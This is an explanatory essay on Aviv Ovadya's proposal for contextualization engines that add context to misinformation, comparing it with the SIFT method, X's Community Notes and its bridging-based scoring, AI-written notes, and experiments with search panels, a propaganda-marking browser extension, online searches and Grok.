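# Aviv Ovadya's "contextualization engines": adding context to misinformation instead of removing it

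## The 2021 proposal: what a contextualization engine would do

A contextualization engine is a tool that takes a piece of online content, such as an article or a photograph, and returns what a person needs to judge it: its source, its origin, and better coverage of the same subject. The technologist Aviv Ovadya proposed the idea in a Medium essay titled *'Contextualization Engines' can fight misinformation without censorship*. Misinformation here means false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it intends to deceive.

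*How can we combat online misinformation?* (Johansson, Enock et al., 2022) sorts the measures that curb the spread of misinformation into three levels: contextualize, slow and remove. Platforms contextualize a post by putting information beside it, such as a fact-check label or a record of where a photograph came from. They slow a post by leaving it up but cutting its reach or advertising revenue, often through downranking, which means showing it to fewer people or placing it lower in a list. Removal, or takedown, means deleting the post or banning the account behind it.

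Removal prevents exposure, but software that screens posts in bulk can delete accurate ones, and a ban can draw attention to its target. Johansson and colleagues cite the conspiracy theorist David Icke, whose mentions on Facebook rose by 84 percent in the week after the company removed his account in 2020. Bans on three other influencers, including Alex Jones, had the opposite effect on Twitter. Downranking leaves posts up. Facebook claimed in 2018 that it cut future views by more than 80 percent on average for posts that fact-checkers had labeled false, but outside researchers have little means of checking that figure. Labels interfere least, and they lower belief in the headlines that carry them. However, fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of posts, and when some false headlines are labeled, readers tend to find the unlabeled false ones more believable.

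In Ovadya's proposal, the reader requests context instead of the platform adding it. The most similar measure that Johansson and colleagues describe is the tipline, an account to which a WhatsApp user can forward a suspicious message and get back any existing fact-check. WhatsApp cannot label messages itself because it encrypts them and cannot read them. In 2022, millions of Brazilians used a tipline bot run by five fact-checking organizations and the nonprofit Meedan with the country's election authority. A contextualization engine would also provide context for items that no fact-checker has examined yet.

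In 2021 Ovadya headed the Thoughtful Technology Project, which he had founded, and was beginning a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. He had two computer science degrees from MIT, and the Belfer Center's profile *Aviv Ovadya* also lists consulting work for Meedan and the fact-checking site Snopes. The Center for Social Media Responsibility's page *Aviv Ovadya* describes him as "one of the few who warned" about platforms' vulnerability to misinformation before the 2016 US election.

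### What happens to an enraging article

The fullest secondhand account of the design comes from the Japanese news site Gigazine. Its English version is a rough translation, so its gist is more reliable than its wording. According to Gigazine, search and recommendation engines help people discover content, while a contextualization engine would help them understand content already in front of them.

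A search engine needs a query, but a person who has just received an article has only the article and a feeling about it. Turning that into a good query is a large part of the work of checking. Google's About this Result, launched in 2021, was a partial counterpart to the contextualization engine. It gives people looking at search results background on a website before they visit it. *Get the full picture with helpful context on websites* (Hebbar, 2022) reported that the feature had been used more than 1.6 billion times. Ovadya's proposal starts later, when the item has arrived, perhaps through a private chat, and the reader is already reacting to it.

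Suppose a friend shares an enraging article, with a photograph of a hospital entrance, alleging that the hospital turned away a dying patient. In Gigazine's account, the reader submits the article to the engine in one or two taps. The engine analyzes the article, which in this case would sensibly include its publisher, date, central allegation and photograph. It then looks for related material in sources that third parties have vetted. It presents the results as a list, so the reader can compare several reports at a glance, as a chat, where the reader can ask whether the photograph shows the right hospital, or as both.

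If the engine finds no good context, it warns the reader. It also alerts fact-checkers to the missing coverage, so that someone can investigate what happened at the hospital.

The warning matters most in "data voids", subjects on which a search returns mostly low-quality pages because nobody reliable has written about them. *SIFT*, a project page on the checking method of that name, lists these among the method's known hazards, since a person who searches in a data void can come away believing the falsehood more firmly. Telling users that the tool has no good context is safer there than showing them whatever it finds. There is also some evidence, from tiplines, that readers' reports to fact-checkers can give an early signal of what is about to spread. During India's 2019 election, according to Johansson and colleagues, messages often reached a WhatsApp tipline before they appeared in the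 large public groups that researchers were monitoring.

### The same moves as SIFT

Much of this design automates SIFT, a method American universities already teach for checking online material. *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019) lists four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. Ovadya's steps closely match these, though that doesn't prove that one came from the other.

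Stopping corresponds to the tap. This is the weakest match, because the engine cannot make anyone pause; readers must already feel some doubt before they use it. Investigating the source corresponds to the analysis of the item. In Caulfield's example, a reader should know before watching a video on the benefits of milk that the dairy industry made it. Finding better coverage corresponds to the search among vetted sources. Caulfield's example is a koala charity's announcement that koalas are extinct. The quickest response may be to ignore the charity and look for the best reporting on the claim.

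Tracing is the most technically demanding task, since the engine must find where a photograph or quotation first appeared and what surrounded it there. It may also be the most useful. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports that, across 49 fact-checking organizations, media shown out of context were the most common category of visual misinformation verified in 2026, ahead of both manipulated images and AI-generated ones. During the 2023 Israel-Hamas war, for example, people circulated pictures of older conflicts, and even video-game footage, as evidence of current events. Such images can be unaltered, so an engine could expose the deception by finding the original.

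Caulfield and Ovadya also both see checking as a way to restore context. Caulfield describes all the moves as ways of "REcontextualizing". He says they sometimes expose a lie, but far more often restore background that the web has stripped away. An engine built on this model can be useful without ever declaring an article true or false.

SIFT is a skill that readers must apply themselves, while a contextualization engine would do the checking for them. According to *SIFT*, people who know the moves do not necessarily use them, and researchers do not know how long the training lasts. Using an engine would take only one or two taps and much less motivation, but the reader may learn nothing. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* uses "metalearning" to mean absorbing the checking procedure well enough to repeat it unaided on a new claim. An engine could correct a user's belief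 about the hospital without making them any better at checking the next article.

### A race against synthetic falsehood

Gigazine reports that Ovadya saw the work as a race against falsehoods made with AI. Ovadya had been making the case for urgency since at least 2018, when *What's Worse Than Fake News?* argued that advances in AI were making it easy to fabricate audio and video, from a leader ordering a nuclear strike to a spouse's voice asking for a bank password. Unless institutions invested quickly, the essay warned, society might pass a point of no return at which nobody could tell what to trust. One of its remedies was infrastructure to certify that a camera had captured a video at a given time and place. Ovadya also cautioned, in a point that applies directly to the later proposal, that labeling something as forged would probably not be enough, because the information had to affect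 how people form beliefs.

Text poses the same problem and is cheaper to fake. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected language models to make propaganda cheaper and harder to detect. Investigators often catch a campaign because its accounts paste identical wording, and a language model can phrase every post differently. Labeling posts one at a time then falls further behind. Context can be reused, since the same reporting about the hospital applies to a thousand rewordings of the hospital story. But the engine helps only once people have it on their phones and trust it, while forgers benefit as soon as the technology works.

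### Reception and warnings

Goldstein and colleagues discussed contextualization engines by name among AI tools that might help readers resist propaganda. Ovadya had attended the October 2021 workshop that informed their study. They thought these engines were less likely than automated fact-checking to label true articles as misinformation. Automated fact-check systems often attach an old debunking to a new and accurate article because the two look alike, or treat a prediction as a false statement of fact. A tool that supplies related reporting doesn't have to judge whether an article is true, so it has fewer chances to misjudge one.

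They also expected such engines to make deep investigation easier by helping readers analyze a source, find good related ones and notice where relevant data is missing. Citing Ovadya, they argued that if investigating takes less effort, web traffic and the revenue it brings can follow what readers are looking for more closely than what advertisers or propagandists want.

Their warnings concern consumer AI tools in general, and Ovadya's design addresses some better than others. They expected the tools to carry social biases, as language models do. Drawing on vetted sources limits how much the model's bias can shape the answer, but the model still selects and summarizes the reports. They feared that a tool built to please its users would confirm users' existing beliefs. A shared pool of sources works against that, at least when the results appear as a list. A chat is riskier, because readers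 can keep rephrasing a question until they get an answer they like. They also worried that people would rely too heavily on the tools. The engine partly addresses this by telling users when a search finds nothing, which reminds them that it has limits.

Another warning is that social media companies might block outside tools, to protect privacy or to keep users engaged. The design is fairly robust to this, because an engine that checks one item at a time, submitted by the reader, needs less access than one that monitors a whole feed. A company could still make it awkward to share items from its app. Goldstein and colleagues also thought that a platform might build its own tool, design it to discourage use, and still show it to Congress as proof that users have plenty of control, in order to head off regulation. No feature of the engine prevents this, because it depends on who owns the engine.

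Interest in the idea has continued. Convergent Research's *Contextualization Engines*, an entry in a database of capabilities it would like to see built, lists Ovadya's essay as its only resource. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a similar layer of context for the entire web. It estimates that covering a tweet with a high-quality model would cost roughly one to ten cents, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers. Forethought expects the harder problems to be getting people to adopt such a tool and to trust good versions but not bad ones.

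### Who vets the sources

The largest gap in the design is in the phrase "vetted by third parties". Someone still has to judge the publishers, even if the engine does not judge their articles.

*Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) describes a browser tool that shows how the choice works in practice. A reader selects a passage, a language model marks propaganda techniques in it, and the tool can add sections of context and sources from a web search. Before the reader sees anything, a filter drops every site that Media Bias/Fact Check, an outside rating service, rates "questionable". This is sensible, because someone who searches for the text of a dubious article may otherwise land on the sites that started the story. But it also makes readers depend on a rater they did not choose and may never have heard of.

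Such raters have become political targets. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, is fighting the US Federal Trade Commission in court. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which firmly sides with NewsGuard, says the agency acted because the conservative broadcaster Newsmax was unhappy with its rating. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that federal appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm that an FTC investigation and an advertising merger settlement had done to the company. Whoever is right, an engine that relied on one rating company would face opposition from that company's opponents, and readers who reject the ratings would have a reason to reject the context too.

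There are several ways to spread the responsibility for choosing publishers, each with a drawback. Readers could pick their own raters, which brings back the problem of people seeking confirmation of their views. Several raters of different leanings could each have a say, but that would probably leave fewer publishers in the pool on the subjects where people most need help. The choice could also depend on agreement among people who usually disagree, as in Community Notes on X and the bridging-based ranking that Ovadya later proposed. Every version still requires a decision about whose reporting counts. Leaving a publisher out of the pool is much milder than a takedown, since its articles stay online, but the publisher will likely call it censorship anyway.

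### Harm that context does not undo

Judging by how the engine works, adding context can replace removing content only when the harm depends on people believing it.

The usual terms don't separate harms that context can correct from harms that it can't. MITRE (2022), a US research nonprofit, distinguishes misinformation, which is false, from disinformation, which is false and intended to deceive, and from malinformation, which takes true information out of context "to mislead, harm, or manipulate". Malinformation covers both kinds of harm. A genuine photograph with a misleading caption makes people believe something untrue, and showing its original setting corrects that. But when someone posts a former partner's private sexual image without consent, the harm is that people see it, and finding its source and date would only confirm that it is real.

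A threat works in a similar way. If a message tells a journalist that the sender knows where the journalist lives, accurate background on the sender may help the police, but it does not undo the threat and may make it more frightening. The same goes for a home address published to invite harassment. Context can also fail with false material. A fabricated sexual image can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake. All these cases call for removing the material, or at least keeping people from finding it. Ovadya's proposal is about misinformation and is not an argument against takedowns of this kind.

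In the harder cases between the clear ones, the harm does result from what people believe, but the person harmed is not the person who could ask for context. Good reporting would refute a false rumor that sends a mob after a stranger, but the stranger's safety depends on whether members of the mob submit the rumor to an engine. Angry people who enjoy a story or gain standing from sharing it have little reason to do so. Goldstein and colleagues argue that ignorance is often rational, because accurate information takes effort to gather and correcting a false belief can bring social penalties. An engine reduces the effort but does much less about the penalties, and a platform facing such a rumor cannot wait for readers to ask for context.

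## Community Notes: context chosen by agreement across political divides

Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), adds context to posts without readers having to ask for it. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note under the post only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Twitter launched the system as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, three months before Ovadya proposed contextualization engines. In May 2022 Ovadya argued for using the same principle, agreement between people who usually disagree, much more widely.

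Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which puts at the top of a feed whatever software predicts a person is most likely to click on, react to or keep watching. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, argued that this rewards people for being divisive, because sensational attacks hold attention, which can be turned into money and power. Bridging-based ranking would instead put first whatever gets a good response from people who usually disagree. Given two articles about immigration, an engagement-based feed favors the one that keeps readers ranting and scrolling, while a bridging-based feed favors the one that helps the two sides understand each other. The software can work from the pattern of reactions without understanding either article, which helps in languages that platforms' software handles poorly.

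In a footnote to his report, Ovadya says the method also applies to search engines and contextualization engines, and links to a policy brief on the latter. An engine that returns a list has to choose what to put first. For the hospital story, it could start with the report that readers with different politics had found useful.

Ovadya also suggested that bridging in feeds "may dramatically reduce the need for moderation", since people would produce less division and hate if it stopped earning them attention. Birdwatch, one of Ovadya's early examples, applies bridging only to the notes, so its record is evidence of how well agreement works for choosing context, but not of whether a bridging feed would make takedowns rarer.

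### How a note passes

Birdwatch began with majority rule. It displayed a note when at least 84 percent of the ratings were positive, and contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side and reject the other side's, so a large enough faction could push its notes through alone. At the end of February 2022 Twitter switched to a bridging formula, which Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, set out. It predicts how each person will rate each note:

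predicted rating = m + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

Here m is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i(user) is how generous a particular rater is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of the scale and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i(note), is the helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain. A note qualifies for display if i(note) is at least 0.40 and counts as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or below. Anything in between needs more ratings.

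Nobody labels raters as left or right. The software estimates the f values from past ratings by finding the numbers that best reproduce them, with a penalty on large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains that the penalty is five times heavier on the i terms than on the f terms. The model therefore attributes the ratings to viewpoint as much as it can, and a note gets a high i(note) only when raters across the scale like it.

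In a hypothetical example, a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, m is 0.2, and every rater has i(user) = 0. On the viewpoint scale, 90 percent of the raters are at +1 and the rest are at −1. Two notes have the fitted values below.

| | i(note) | f(note) | Rating from the +1 side | Rating from the −1 side | Plain average | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 | Yes |
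| Note B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.77 | No |

Note B has the higher average rating because the larger side strongly favors it, but only Note A passes, because its i(note) is above 0.40 and Note B's is not. Note B may still be accurate, since the formula has no term for truth. A correction that one side rejects gets the same score whether the correction is slanted or that side is wrong.

The notes that do pass seem to be reliable, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97 percent of notes on these subjects entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues belong to X's own Community Notes team, but outside researchers did the study.

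The change of formula may also have affected the raters. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes from the months before and after the change. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps afterward, although the share of negative relationships between them rose from 32 to 39 percent. Outside evaluators judged 160 of the notes and scored the later ones higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The pool of contributors was also growing at the time, so the formula may not be the only cause of these changes.

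### What a note does to a post

A displayed note seems to cut further sharing by about half, based on two estimates that Miller and colleagues cite. Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with composites of similar posts without them, and found that reposts fell 46 percent once a note was attached. Another team found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and raised the odds that their authors would delete them by 103 percent.

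Earlier findings were less consistent. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, point out that one group of researchers first reported a 61 percent reduction in spread and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. A different study found that authors gained likes and followers after their posts received notes. Some of this conflict may arise because the studies measured different things. If most of the sharing happens before a note appears, the note can halve later sharing but barely change the total.

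Neither X nor Meta automatically reduces the reach of a post with a note, so any effect notes have comes from how people react to them. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that notes draw angrier and more disgusted replies to the misleading post. The results on belief are more encouraging. Borenstein and colleagues report that people who saw notes were better at identifying misleading posts, and that they trusted notes more than bare warning flags, whatever their politics.

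Notes do not seem to reduce later misleading posts by the people they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared X users whose posts had received a displayed note between October 2022 and June 2024 with users whose matched posts had a proposed note that never appeared. A language model scored the users' later posts for misleading content, and there was no detectable difference between the groups. This casts some doubt on the hope that changing what gets attention will change what people produce, although a note is a much weaker penalty than losing one's place in the feed.

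### Late, rare and sometimes withdrawn

A note may appear after most of a post's audience has already seen it. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours between a post and its displayed note, and a half-life for reposts of about six hours. If reposting halved every six hours, about 95 percent of it would be over by hour 26. Real posts are less regular, and many notes may appear faster than the average, but a 46 percent cut in the remaining reposts reduces the total by much less than 46 percent.

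Most proposed notes never appear. Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that X had displayed only 10 percent of them. Bertani and colleagues cite a figure for posts rather than notes: of the posts with at least one proposed note, about 13 percent had a note displayed. A low rate isn't necessarily a failure, since some proposals are poor and some posts need no correction. But part of the problem is a shortage of raters. Miller and colleagues say that a note needs about ten ratings to pass, and 54 percent of the notes still undecided have fewer.

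A displayed note can later disappear because X keeps recalculating its score as ratings come in. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later disappeared, so only about 7 percent of all proposed notes appeared and stayed up. Once displayed, a note quickly draws many new ratings. Raters who share the note writer's outlook mostly support it, while those with the opposite outlook mostly vote it down, so the note can lose the agreement that got it displayed.

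Some efforts to vote down notes are organized. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine and won helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost that status within about a day. Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals by that channel and one other.

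X has tried to address the delay. According to a public comment to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), criticism of slow notes led X to begin piloting a new scoring method in November 2025. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* that in July 2026 X was also working on alerts for people who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later received a note. Alerts could reach people who have already scrolled past the falsehood, but they can't undo what those people did in the meantime.

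### Where the sides do not agree

More volunteers and faster software would help with delays, but less so when one side refuses to approve a true note. Bertani and colleagues cite research by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggesting that the more polarizing a post is, the less likely it is to get a note that passes. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on health and politics are also more likely to disappear after being displayed.

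*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. A right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press results page while the count was updating, and presented the changing numbers as evidence that officials were rigging the election against Spencer Pratt. Elon Musk, X's owner, helped spread the allegation. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly published the details. People and AI programs proposed notes, but none passed.

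A larger count supports the same conclusion. Before the November 2026 midterms, NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 percent of the false election claims it examined, and that only 13 posts had received a correction, as reported in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard sells reliability ratings, so it has a commercial interest in showing that crowds are not enough, but its result is what we would expect from the formula. If one party's supporters believe an election rumor and vote down the corrections, each correction resembles Note B.

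Notes most often fail to appear on political falsehoods, which seriously limits their use as a substitute for removal. Taking down political falsehoods attracts the loudest charges of censorship, so this is where a platform would most like an alternative.

### AI writers

AI programs now write about half the notes that X displays. Since September 2025, X has let developers run programs that propose notes, which human raters then judge like any others. A new program must first submit 50 trial notes and pass automatic checks for broken links, abuse and opinionated wording. After that, the number of notes it can submit each day depends on how raters judge its notes.

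The biggest producer is X's own program, the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues describe. It starts with posts on which users have requested a note or asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether a claim is true. One model predicts which posts could get a displayed note and discards the rest, including about 83 percent of those in the largest feed. Two versions of Grok then search the web and draft notes. Other models discard drafts that raters would probably dislike and check that a source cited for an image contains that image. Once a note is submitted, the program checks its ratings every minute and can delete the note after as few as three ratings if it seems bound to fail.

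In June 2026 the Community Writer proposed 41 percent of all notes and wrote 52 percent of those that passed, while using 22 percent of contributors' ratings. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, follows the AI share independently in its *AI Community Notes tracker* and has also put it at about half. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 percent in the year after X admitted AI writers. Much of the increase is new coverage, since 42 percent of posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a human, and 30 percent had none proposed by AI.

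The gain in speed is harder to judge. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time. But half the posts in the largest feed were more than three hours old when they entered it, and every note still has to wait for human ratings.

AI writers also do little for divisive cases. X trained the Community Writer on what raters had liked before, and each stage selects for notes that will pass. This is a sensible use of volunteers' time, but the program can drop a divisive post before drafting anything because a note on it would probably fail. DiResta's independent AI note writer for election rumors has a more basic problem finding sources. Notes must link to one, but many state and local government websites block bots, so the program often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker has repeated what an election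 official already said.

DiResta also found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but X's software increasingly determines which notes they choose from. This is in tension with the founding idea that users, not the platform, control the context.

### Meta and other platforms

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted versions of the system. Meta has replaced its third-party fact-checking program in the United States with notes. According to Meta's page *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, the feature is fully launched only in the United States, and tests are beginning in 16 Latin American countries. The fact-checking program continues outside the United States for now.

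Meta uses a rule similar to X's, under which contributors who have disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful. Some details of Meta's system address the problems above better. A note's status locks after two weeks, which limits how long a campaign can try to get the note taken down. Contributors can approve copying a note to near-identical posts, and Meta already notifies some people who reposted or commented on a post before its note appeared.

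The switch also meant that Facebook stopped downranking posts in the United States that fact-checkers had labeled false, and it does not downrank posts with community notes in the same way. Any comparison of the two systems has to account for the loss of this downranking as well as the loss of professional labels.

Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes, and it says that notes do not replace content moderation.

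### Notes beside the engine

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) treats Community Notes as one of the tools people have invented to restore context that a new medium removes. Ovadya's engine has the same purpose, but it uses vetted sources to provide context on any item when a user asks. Community Notes appear on selected public posts without the reader asking, and a person writes each note for the specific post.

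The great advantage of notes is that they appear without anyone asking for them. An angry person sharing a rumor about a stranger would not submit it to an engine, but may still see a note. But notes don't reach private chats. Meta's notes don't cover messages or private posts, where a forwarded article is hardest for others to correct. An engine could also answer within seconds, while the rumor is still spreading.

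Community Notes doesn't need an outside company to approve a list of publishers, because raters judge each note along with its link. This avoids some of the political trouble that rating companies attract, but notes still draw on professional fact-checking. Borenstein and colleagues, whose finding X's team cites, found that a note about an already documented falsehood is twice as likely to cite a fact-checker as any other kind of source. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore reduce the evidence available for its own notes.

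The two designs have become more similar. X's users can now request a note, and an AI program may respond by searching the web and drafting one, which is much of what Ovadya described. The requester then has to wait for the raters, and on a divisive subject may never get an answer. An engine that followed Ovadya's footnote could avoid this by using agreement to order its results instead of to decide whether to show any. It would show Note A above Note B, and would still show notes like B when there were no others. But it would also show slanted notes, since the formula can't distinguish them from accurate ones that one side dislikes.

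## Tests of search results, browser tools and AI assistants that supply context

Context helps only if people read it and then judge the original item better. Researchers have tested this with panels in search results, a browser extension, ordinary web searches and AI assistants, each of which shares parts of Ovadya's design. The results are mixed and depend heavily on which sources a tool uses and what the researchers measured.

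### Panels and news links on DuckDuckGo

In early 2023, researchers ran a field experiment with DuckDuckGo, a search engine that handles nearly 100 million queries a day. It covered people who searched in any of six languages for terms related to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and whose results included a Russian state-affiliated outlet with a record of publishing falsehoods, such as RT. An outlet counted as low-quality only if at least three independent organizations rated it extremely poor and none rated it better. Over twelve weeks, the researchers randomly made one of nine changes to each of 463,024 results pages or left it unchanged for comparison.

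Two of the changes downranked the Russian outlets. The stronger one lowered their rank by an average factor of 8, and their click rate fell from 5.84 to 2.90 percent. The weaker one cut clicks by nearly 30 percent.

Six changes added an information panel, which showed one of three short messages either above or beside the results. All three messages quoted Wikipedia's article on the invasion and linked to it. One gave the number of people the war had displaced. Another reported that the UN General Assembly had condemned the invasion and that the International Court of Justice had ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. The third described mass arrests of Russian protesters and censorship of the Russian media, including a ban on the words "war" and "invasion". None of the panels significantly reduced clicks on the Russian outlets, and people clicked the links in the panels at most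 0.27 percent of the time.

The last change added a row of news headlines about the subject of the search. It raised clicks on news by 40 percent, though a software error lost the first month of clicks on those headlines and the researchers had to estimate them. Clicks on the Russian outlets fell a little, but the drop could have been due to chance.

The row of headlines is the closest of these to Ovadya's engine because it offers other reporting on the same subject. The panels are less similar. They gave general facts about the war, so someone about to open an RT story about a particular attack learned nothing about that attack from them. Both kinds of context appeared without being requested, before the person had read the item.

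Clicks are a good measure of whether a site gets an audience, which downranking is meant to change, but a poor measure of readers' judgment. Someone might read the panel, open RT anyway to see how Russian state media tell the story, and believe less of it than they would have without the panel. The researchers didn't ask anyone what they believed, so their result doesn't show whether the panels made readers more skeptical.

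Still, clicks measure whether people choose to read context, which surveys tend to miss because their participants are paid to read corrections. DuckDuckGo's users almost never followed the link to reliable background in front of them. People who submit an article to an engine have chosen to look for context, so they would probably read it more carefully, but there may be far fewer of them.

People in the experiment chose one of the top three results 62 percent of the time, and each step down the page cut the odds of a click by 22 percent on average. So few readers will open a report that an engine lists eighth, even though the engine hasn't removed it.

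### A browser extension that marks propaganda

The experiment in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* measured readers' thinking rather than their clicks. It used the browser extension that marks propaganda techniques in a passage and can add sourced context. The researchers divided 506 native English speakers into five groups. One group got no help, and another read an overview of 14 propaganda techniques. The other three used the extension on one article and then read a second article without it. The extension marked techniques for all three groups, adding explanations for one, context for another, and both for the third. A week later, 424 of the participants read another article, again without the extension.

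While they had the extension, all three groups scored higher on critical thinking than the group with no help. The gain disappeared on the second article and had not returned a week later. The researchers concluded that people had used the tool as a "crutch".

The group that got context without explanations showed the weakest gain. It only just differed from the group with no help (p = 0.048) and did not differ significantly from the group that only read the overview. The group that got everything did best. This suggests that readers benefit from being told why a passage is manipulative, and that context alone may not be enough. But the comparison is rough because the groups with the extension read a different article from the groups without it. The critical thinking scores also came from questionnaires in which people described their own thinking.

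Participants who had used the extension felt more aware of propaganda but were no better than the others at identifying propagandistic statements. This is worrying because a reader who feels well protected may check less.

The extension works much like Ovadya's engine. The main difference is that it also judges the text by marking it as propaganda. The fading matters less for an engine than it would for a course in SIFT, which has to work after the course ends. An engine only has to improve people's judgment while they are using it, but self-reported critical thinking is only weak evidence of that.

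### Searching to check a false story

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which they gave Americans popular recent articles and told some of them to search online before deciding whether each article was true. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe the articles that professional fact-checkers rated false or misleading.

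| Experiment | When people judged the articles | Rise in the chance of rating a false article true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | Within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | Within 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3. Same articles as in 2, new people | 3 to 6 months later | 6.6 points |
| 4. COVID-19 articles, before and after searching | Within 72 hours | 6.7 points |
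| 5. Searchers compared with non-searchers, with searches recorded | Within 72 hours | 10.7 points |

In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. In the third experiment, fact-checkers had had months to catch up, but the extra time made almost no difference.

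Part of the effect may be that searching raises belief in whatever a person looks up. In the fifth experiment, searching also made people 15 points more likely to believe true articles. But the recorded searches suggest that unreliable results also contribute. Of the people who looked up a false article, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable site among Google's top ten results, compared with 15 percent for true articles. Belief in the falsehood rose among people whose results were at least 10 percent unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones.

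One of the false articles, for example, had a headline warning that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Reliable outlets write about famine but rarely use that phrase, while low-quality sites copy stories and wording from one another. A person who searches for the phrase therefore finds several sites that seem to confirm the story independently. Unreliable sites appeared in 63 percent of the searches in which people put "engineered" before "famine", and in none of their searches for famine without that word.

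About 9 percent of all the searches repeated an article's headline or web address. Of these, 77 percent returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of the other searches. Some of that gap exists because the original article appeared in the results, but a large gap remains when that article is excluded (57 percent compared with 18 percent). People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search by headline or web address.

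This matters a great deal for Ovadya's engine, because it receives a headline and a web address when a reader shares an article with one tap. If it just searched the open web for them, it would automate the habit that misled these people. It has to work out the underlying claim and search for that in neutral words. Restricting the search to vetted sources then removes the copies, and the engine warns readers about data voids, where no other results remain.

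The experiments support the first half of that design better than the second. They suggest that unreliable results cause the harm, so filtering them out should help. They didn't test a warning, and some readers might take an absence of mainstream coverage as proof that the press is hiding the story. People who saw only very reliable sites were still about as likely to believe the false article as people who hadn't searched, so vetting may prevent harm without correcting the belief. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main finding, however, because people's choice of search terms affected which results they saw.

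By contrast, in an earlier experiment, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and rated them less credible after searching online, with the average rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. The two sets of results may differ because many good rebuttals already exist for some falsehoods and none for others. That is a reason for an engine to check what coverage exists before it answers.

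Language models also check facts better when people choose good sources for them. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models had to match PolitiFact's graded verdicts, which is harder than choosing between true and false. Without outside sources, they scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. They still did poorly with extra reasoning and web search, but improved when the researchers supplied curated evidence. Stronger models have come out since, but even a very capable model needs reliable sources for very recent events.

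### Asking Grok

Grok, X's AI assistant, is now the most widely used tool similar to a contextualization engine. A user who doubts a post can tag Grok in a reply, typically asking "is this true?", and usually gets a public answer within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant on X, between February and September 2025.

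Grok can confirm that a post is accurate, but X's rules don't allow Community Notes to display a note doing so. The notes therefore can't help a reader who wrongly doubts a true post. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4 percent of the questioned posts as true. Only 3.3 percent of the questioned posts had a displayed note of any kind.

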